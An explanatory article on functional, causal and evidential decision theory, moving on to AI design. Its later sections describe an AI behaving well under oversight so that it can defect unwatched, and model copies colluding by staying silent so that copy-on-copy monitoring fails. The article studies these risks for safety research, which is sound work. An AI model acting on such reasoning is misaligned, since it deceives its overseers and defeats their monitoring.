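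Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so functional decision theory (FDT) treats his prediction as depending on that function's output. It doesn't treat the smoking lesion this way, because the lesion computes nothing about the agent's decision. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes and smokes, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no consistent agent could choose.

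In symbols, where V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and P and G are its beliefs and its graph, the two theories choose the act a that maximises:

- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function, while causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on the act. After observing x, a CDT agent updates its beliefs on x, while an FDT agent uses x to select which output to intervene on, the one its function gives for input x.

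Parfit's hitchhiker shows what this achieves. An agent is dying in the desert, which would cost it the equivalent of $1,000,000. A driver will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents both see that paying would only make them poorer, so neither can honestly promise to pay. If the driver misjudges either kind of agent 1% of the time, the expected losses are:

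- An agent that would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- An agent that would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

An FDT agent pays the driver because, at the cash machine, it evaluates refusing by supposing that its function outputs "refuse" in this situation, in which case the driver would probably have left it behind. The same reasoning leads it to leave the $1,000 when it sees two full boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where it does as well as a CDT agent that had bound itself in advance.

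FDT also differs from EDT in cases where the agent knows its own mind perfectly. Suppose there is a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because the termites don't depend on its decision function. A policy of paying would only change when it receives letters, and would cost it $1,000 whenever there were no termites.

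### What if the function had a different output?

FDT requires the agent to work out what would follow if its decision function gave an output that it logically cannot give. A fixed function always gives the same output for the same input, so if it outputs "one-box", there is no possible world in which it outputs "two-box" for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula avoids the problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph of the logical dependencies. Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has shown how to do the same for logical structure.

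They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This comparison applies only to agents that don't yet know what they will do. Yudkowsky relied on the same ignorance in 2010, when he wrote that a timeless agent imagines impossible worlds without knowing which ones are impossible. But the FDT agent in the later paper is almost sure that it will one-box, and it still has to imagine its decision function giving a different output.

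*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) objects that FDT requires agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods. Schwarz had refereed the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that the agent two-boxes would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it was full, and that it contained a round square. An agent could avoid this by refusing to draw some of the consequences, but its probabilities would then be incoherent, and the theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Joyce to support FDT assumes coherence.

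Schwarz wondered why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. This works when a predictor has examined the agent, because a different disposition would have caused a different prediction. It helps less in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because supposing that you had a different disposition doesn't by itself change your twin's. FDT needs the impossible supposition to make the two change together.

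### A bomb in the left-hand box

The best-known objection to FDT would apply even if someone solved this technical problem. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) asks you to choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right. Otherwise, she put nothing there. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

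FDT recommends taking Left, because if your function output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. MacAskill finds this absurd. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the best option when you are certain what each one will bring. This principle rules out Left here, because you can see the bomb.

Abram Demski, who worked on decision theory at MIRI, answered in a comment on the critique that we should judge a policy by its expected utility under the prior probabilities that define the problem. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left costs nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion, when the agent burns to death. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski added that a decision problem should specify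 how agents come to face it, and that under Bomb's description, anyone who would take Left is astronomically unlikely to see the bomb. On this view, the burning is an unlucky result of a good policy, so it is no reason to reject the policy.

MacAskill objected to judging choices by the prior. Imagine you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Your prior favours avocado, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski pointed out that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever you turn out to like, so this case doesn't count against judging policies by the prior.

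Another commenter noticed that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated version of you sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, so UDT's recommendation matches common sense. The two conflict only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

Demski shows that FDT isn't confused in Bomb, since Left is the better policy to have had, but not that someone who can see the bomb should still follow that policy. A designer choosing a policy for a machine has a good reason to judge it in advance, but doing so requires trusting the prior. If the designer had greatly overestimated the predictor's accuracy, a machine that never revised that estimate would keep taking the bomb.

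### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a result exactly when ours does not. If the sign marks negative numbers there too, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it marks positive numbers there, they compute the same function in different notation. The physical processes are the same in either case, so whether the calculators match depends on how we interpret their outputs. An FDT agent's choice would therefore depend on an arbitrary interpretation of what went on in the predictor's head.

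Defenders accept that this is a serious obstacle, but they think other subjects need facts about computation too. Anyone who holds that a mind's experiences depend on the computation it performs, not on the material it is made of, also has to say which computations a physical system is running. This reply does not explain how to identify those computations.

A related objection concerns crude predictors. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor knows only your nationality. He isn't running anything like your algorithm, so FDT apparently treats the correlation as a coincidence and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most realistic Newcomb problems are like this. If so, FDT doesn't recommend one-boxing in most realistic cases, even though one-boxing was the answer that motivated it. Demski suggested accepting two-boxing in these cases. That seems reasonable,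 and it brings FDT close to Neal's defence of CDT, which says one should two-box against predictors who rely on statistical patterns.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice must flip abruptly at some point as a predictor's method goes from a crude correlation to a full simulation. But every expected utility theory has such thresholds, because a tiny change in the odds can tip a close decision.

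### Which agents do better?

The case for FDT rests largely on the claim that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which cases are counted. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody will ever learn what you did. Among people who are actually being blackmailed, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if we also count the cases in which nobody blackmails them because others know they would refuse.

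He adds a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse even when we count more widely. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make your life miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having the child. A defender can again evaluate the policy from before you existed, but it seems strange to make yourself miserable to secure an existence you already have.

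CDT agents can also do better than TDT or UDT agents in a mixed population. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) describes a group of mostly TDT or UDT agents and a few CDT agents, paired at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. With the payoffs from the programmers' game and 10% CDT agents, the majority does best to cooperate and averages 1.8, while the CDT agents defect and average 2.8. Wei Dai lists this among several unsolved problems and says he isn't sure that UDT is even on the right track. He thinks MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of thought as a set of new puzzles instead of a clear advance.

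Both philosophers suggest ways to get much of FDT's benefit without adopting it. Schwarz would change the agent's values. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate, and one with enough pride will refuse blackmail. MacAskill prefers "global" CDT, which applies the causal test separately to acts, characters and rules. Under this theory, defecting can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He expects the best procedure to program into an AI to be much messier than any of these theories, because it would depend on the AI's environment and computing resources.

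### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

A proposal from July 2026 aims to keep FDT's recommendations while conceding to its critics that following them is sometimes irrational. Both sides agree that an agent who can bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. She could therefore commit now to always acting as it would have been good to have committed herself to act. If she kept this commitment, she would behave like an FDT agent, but she needn't claim that her choices change the past or that taking the bomb is rational. Decision theory would study which acts are rational, and "commitment theory" would study when we should bind our future selves to be irrational.

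Christopher Meacham published a similar rule in 2010, called cohesive decision theory, under which you should do what you would have committed to in advance. But Meacham offered it as a theory of rational choice, so it implies that taking the bomb is rational.

The commitment reading explains why the two camps misunderstand each other, and it fits a causal theorist's existing views on precommitment. But a commitment made today can't cause a prediction made yesterday, which is also the weakness of Son-of-CDT. The proposal's author dismisses this problem for humans, because nobody has modelled our earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. It could matter a good deal for an AI whose original code an adversary might hold, as in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail. The proposal also leaves open whether anyone could keep such a commitment when faced with a bomb, and its author thinks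 a full justification would have to return to the metaphysics it was meant to avoid.

### One-boxing for causal reasons

A causal theorist can also justify one-boxing within CDT. Neal argues that an agent who might be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to one-box, but the argument covers only predictors who simulate the chooser. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far it extends. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to being the simulation. If it is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million; if it isn't, one-boxing loses $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets.

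If the predictor is only 75% accurate, the agent can imagine that he tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. Philosophers dispute how to calculate the probability that the agent is the simulation. It is one third if the agent counts each possible copy of itself equally, and one quarter if the agent first splits its belief evenly between heads and tails. The paper generalises the first method, known as thirding. Earlier work had shown that CDT combined with thirding permits the ex ante optimal policy whenever all the connections run through exact copies.

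Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and partial look-alikes. They describe each one with a dependence function, which maps the agent's probability of acting in a certain way to the predictor's or look-alike's probability of doing the same. In one example, an agent has a twin who is similar to her but more indecisive. The agent can model the twin as running three simulations of her, then following the majority five times in six and doing the opposite otherwise. Exact simulation models exist only for certain polynomial dependence functions. But a series of such models can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, and their best policies approach those of the original problem. If the function is also differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, they can assign self-locating beliefs directly and prove that CDT then permits every ex ante optimal policy.

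CDT may also permit worse policies. In the version of Bomb where the simulation sees a bomb too, an agent settled on taking Right thinks it is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation, so Left looks terrible. An agent settled on Left would almost never see a bomb in reality, so if it sees one, it concludes that it is the simulation and that choosing Left will spare the real person. Each agent therefore approves of its own choice. The method also needs someone to supply the dependence function, much as FDT needs someone to supply its graph.

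The approach fails when the dependence function jumps. Suppose a predictor fills the box only if the agent is at least 90% likely to one-box. No finite number of simulated choices can show for certain whether the agent meets that threshold. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always reconcile CDT with the ex ante optimal policy. Their results also require the choices of the agent's look-alikes to be independent random draws once the look-alikes' policies are fixed, and they show that this assumption can't be relaxed either.

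## Causal reasoning in AI designs and in trained models

Critics object that CDT ignores non-causal links between agents, but some alignment researchers have wanted an AI that ignores them. They hoped to build a myopic agent, which does not choose its acts for their effects on later decisions. Such an agent would have no reason to behave well in training in order to get the chance to misbehave after release.

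Rewarding an AI for each step separately may not make it myopic if it takes non-causal links into account. Suppose an AI earns a new score every day and cares only about today's. It can give up 1 point today so that tomorrow's version of itself gets 3. A CDT agent keeps the point. An EDT agent that doesn't yet know what yesterday's version did will probably give it up, because the two versions reason the same way, so giving up a point today is evidence that yesterday's version did too. A series of such agents would behave like one agent with long-term plans.

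### An agent that ignores its effects on other agents

CDT blocks this route to long-term planning, but an AI can still plan through ordinary causation, by behaving well in training to cause its overseers to trust it and release it. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) therefore proposes a modified theory called Lonely CDT. The proposal assumes that nobody can yet define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so it may be easier to forbid something broader that includes deception. A simple limit on how far ahead the AI plans would be hard to set, because a limit short enough to rule out deception could make the AI useless.

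Like a CDT agent, an LCDT agent uses a causal graph, but before it chooses, it cuts the last link in every path from its act to another agent's decision. It counts its later self as another agent. To predict what these agents will do, it starts from a fixed guess about its own behaviour, works out how they would respond to that behaviour on average, and assumes they will respond that way whatever it actually does. It makes these cuts only while choosing, so it can still learn an accurate model of how its acts affect people.

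A toy problem shows what the cuts achieve. An AI passes through one step with an overseer and then one without, and it can't tell which step it is at. Defecting at the overseen step pays 1 and ends the game. Cooperating there pays nothing but takes the AI to the unoverseen step, where defecting pays 4 and cooperating pays 0. If the AI defects with a fixed probability p at each step, its expected payoff is:

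p × 1 + (1 − p) × p × 4 = 5p − 4p²

This is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 1.56. The post's figure of 1/3 is the answer to an older puzzle with the same structure and different payoffs. An AI following this policy has a 23% chance of passing the overseen step and then defecting where nobody is watching. CDT can permit the policy because, under the thirding method that Cooper and colleagues use, an agent settled on p = 5/8 assigns probability 8/11 to being at the overseen step, and both acts then look equally good.

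An LCDT agent always defects. It assumes that its act can't change what the overseer does, so cooperating seems to gain it nothing, while defecting would get it 4 if it has already reached the step without oversight. But it gets only 1, because it defects at the first step, in front of the overseer. The designers want this result. They expect LCDT to make an AI with bad aims reveal them in training, while people can still correct it, though they don't expect it to give the AI good aims.

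The drawback is that an LCDT agent thinks it can influence almost nothing. It sees no point in asking a person to open a door, and if a person scores its answers, it is indifferent between all of them. One critic imagined an LCDT agent that could burn someone's kite but must assume that doing so won't affect what the owner does next. After burning it, the agent could be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the owner is still flying it. Such an agent might also delete itself to free up disk space, on the assumption that its later self would carry on as before.

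A defender of the proposal accepted the inconsistency because it arises only when the agent chooses, not when it learns. He also accepted that the agent might delete itself, because it would do so in training, where its developers could see the problem and fix it. The plan was to use LCDT agents mainly to imitate other systems, which requires predicting people but not influencing them. The main example is HCH, an imagined system in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. But a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person may count as an agent. An LCDT agent would then assume that it can't affect parts of its own simulation and might run the simulation badly.

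The safety guarantee also depends on labelling agents correctly. If the AI models a person as a collection of parts, none of which is an agent, it cuts no causal links and is free to deceive her. LCDT does not rule out every long-term plan either. An LCDT agent might start building a factory because it already expects its later self to finish the job, provided that no agent's decision lies on the path between the first step and the result.

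These problems make LCDT more useful as an illustration than as a design for a general-purpose AI. It shows that CDT is not myopic enough to prevent deception, and that cutting the causal links CDT keeps removes much of what makes an assistant useful. Yudkowsky has suggested that a first AI might use CDT if it reasoned only about nearby things. This would also give up some usefulness for safety, but by restricting what the AI thinks about, whereas LCDT distorts what the AI believes while it chooses.

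### When an overseer scores the act

An approval-directed agent tries to choose the act that will get the highest score from its overseer. In 2019, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld showed that the agent's behavior in Newcomb-like problems depends on how the overseer computes approval as well as on the agent's own decision theory.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes. If the overseer scores each act by its expected value according to EDT, one-boxing scores higher. The agent's choice causes its score, so even a CDT agent one-boxes. If the overseer instead looks inside the boxes and scores the agent by the money it receives, the agent faces the original problem again, with the score in place of money. A CDT agent then two-boxes, whatever decision theory the overseer holds.

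A developer could thus design an agent to use CDT and still get behaviour that fits EDT, or the reverse. This matters for language models because developers often train them on scores from people or other models, and those scores may reflect a different decision theory from the one the developer intended.

### Why training can favour causal reasoning

Developers do not write a decision theory into a language model, but they shape its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning (RL), which makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. There are theoretical reasons to expect RL to favour CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, when the reward depends on the agent's general policy as well as on its act, RL agents that learn the value of each act and explore enough can settle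 only on policies characteristic of CDT.

A commenter on the experiment explained the reason with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the model's probability of one-boxing, and let the predictor pay it 10p, minus 1 if it one-boxes on this attempt. Always one-boxing earns 9, while always two-boxing earns 0. But RL compares many attempts by the same model, all with the same p, so the attempts that two-box always score 1 more than those that one-box. Training therefore makes two-boxing more likely, which lowers p and reduces the model's reward.

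This resembles Greene's first experiment, which varies the act and holds the agent's theory fixed. An evolutionary method would be more like his second, because it would create many slightly different models, each with its own value of p, and keep those that earned most. This could favour one-boxing.

### The experiment on Kimi

The 2026 experiment tested whether training of this kind also changes a model's statements about decision theory. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts, each a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two market vendors must each choose whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, each instance writes a haiku and cooperates only if it mentions a river. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably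 recognised the game.

Each instance got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A lone cooperator lost 1 point, while a lone defector gained 2 in half of the prompts and 10 in the rest. At each step, Kimi produced 16 answers to a prompt, and each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it.

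With the smaller payoff, if a share q of a large group cooperates, the scores are:

- Cooperators: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1
- Defectors: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q
- The whole group: q × (2q − 1) + (1 − q) × 2q = q

Defectors always score 1 point more than cooperators, so training reinforces defection whenever the group contains both. For example, if 90% cooperate, cooperators score 0.8, defectors score 1.8, and the group averages 0.9. The average falls as defection spreads, reaching 0 when everyone defects.

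Some readers thought a training method that lowers average reward must be broken. Others replied that it works as intended, since it improves the model's score against fixed opponents. A developer who wanted cooperation could instead reward the pair's total. The reward would then be 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when researchers asked it for the correct decision theory, over 1,000 samples. They also tested it on DTBench, a multiple-choice test on Newcomb-like problems, using the questions about its own views. On 24 questions, Kimi switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it switched the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies; others involved predictors, several parties or abstract questions, so the change spread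 well beyond the kind of game Kimi had trained on. Its accuracy on DTBench's factual questions stayed just under 90%.

Kimi's new opinion was not very stable, however. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. LessWrong's users mostly favour cooperation, and Kimi's written reasoning showed it reasoning its way to agreeing with them. Kimi may have learned to associate defection with CDT instead of adopting CDT as a general method.

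Defecting in these games doesn't prove that a model follows CDT, because EDT can recommend defecting too. Two instances of a model share a probability of cooperating, but each makes its own random draw, so they can act differently. If Kimi knew that probability exactly, its own choice would give it no further evidence about the other instance's choice, and EDT would recommend defecting. If Kimi instead considered every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely, the chance that the other instance cooperates would be two-thirds given that Kimi cooperates and one-third given that it defects. Cooperating would then have an expected value of 1/3 of a point and defecting 2/3, so EDT would still recommend defecting. EDT recommends cooperating only if the two choices are more strongly correlated than this.

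The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed a very simple environment to make it easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general multi-agent training might also push models towards CDT, and there could be far more of that training, but the pressure might be much weaker and noisier. Developers might easily override it with other training. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

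They also suggest that a developer could counter this by teaching the model to choose the policy it would want all its instances to follow. With the smaller payoff for a lone defector, the model would always cooperate, and training would have no defection to reinforce. This works less well if a lone defector gets 4 points, because the best shared policy is then to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that can't randomise reliably might drift towards defection again, unless the developer gives it a random number generator.

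### What current models favour

The evidence so far suggests that newer models favour CDT less than older ones do, whereas the opposite might be expected if RL generally pushed models towards CDT. This evidence comes mainly from DTBench, a benchmark created by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, DTBench has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers, such as questions about what CDT recommends in a given case. Random guessing scores 40% on these. It also has 130 attitude questions about what the model itself favours, for instance whether to one-box.

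Oesterheld and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with better capability scores also tended to give answers that fit EDT. The benchmark's developers later found the same pattern across companies, with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation was 0.97 for Anthropic's models and roughly 0.5 for OpenAI's. But the correlation with release date was also 0.97 for Anthropic's flagship models, so the pattern may be due to something other than capability that changed steadily from one model to the next.

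Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), also linked greater capability to attitudes more favourable to EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, repeats the finding. It adds that both capability and agreement with EDT rose when models did more computation before answering.

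"EDT" may be the wrong name for what these models favour, because DTBench doesn't score FDT separately and the two theories give the same answer to most of its questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each named FDT in all 100 samples.

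One explanation is that better reasoners see what is wrong with CDT. Another is that all models lean towards EDT equally, and more capable models are better at working out which answer fits it. But in the benchmark's results, among models that understood a particular scenario equally well, those with higher overall capability still favoured EDT more, so differences in understanding can't be the whole explanation.

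Models may also learn their views on decision theory from training data that includes LessWrong, whose users overwhelmingly favour one-boxing, or text the forum has influenced. Other companies' models could pick up the same views by training on Claude's outputs. In one transcript that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 faced a variant of the termite letter and refused to pay, as FDT recommends. But its answer seems to be at least partly recall, because it also recognised the problem, named the Yudkowsky and Soares paper it came from, and noted which answer they expected.

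Models may also give the answers they expect users to want. Someone who asks about FDT probably favors it, since few other people have heard of it. In one test, Fable 5 two-boxed by default but one-boxed when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers think. Some of DTBench's attitude questions also measure things other than attitudes toward decision theories. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes a question in which an assistant notices that a programmer's AI agent will act more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. In all four samples, Opus 4.7 answered that the assistant did not need to warn the programmer. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could give it without having any view about CDT.

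These explanations are compatible with each other, and the Kimi experiment doesn't contradict the trend. A person who worked on DTBench took the trend as a sign that AI companies are not yet doing much of the kind of multi-agent training that would favour CDT. If they do more of it, the benchmark might detect the change.

### How models treat agents like themselves

Stated views are only indirect evidence of what a model will do when it meets a copy. Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly. They told nine models how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

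Six models, including Kimi K2.6, defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the players' joint welfare, which suggests they treated similarity as evidence about what the opponent would do. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. A small Claude model can thus defect against a near-copy even though Anthropic's larger models favour cooperation on DTBench.

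The models also relied on the scores fairly crudely. An agent that reasoned carefully about evidence would consider what a score measured, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Three models cooperated in some samples when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Cooperation between copies of a model could be useful or dangerous, depending on what they cooperate on. Anthropic notes that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with one another without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. Suppose a developer rewards a model for reporting misconduct by its copies. A CDT model would report a copy whenever the reward was worth having. A model that considered non-causal links might stay silent, because its silence would be evidence that the copies monitoring it would stay silent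 too.

CDT would make this kind of collusion harder, and the Kimi researchers think it could also rule out some ways misaligned models might take over. But they warn that CDT agents may be more likely to fight turf wars with one another, which could damage a company's internal security. They also worry that CDT would prevent powerful AIs from recognising forms of cooperation that could be crucial for avoiding the worst futures.

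Companies have commercial reasons to make copies of their models work well together, and rewarding whole teams would discourage defection. Some commenters on the experiment expect this to push models away from CDT as well. Others reply that a company needs only something like Son-of-CDT, which would cooperate when its developer gains from cooperation.
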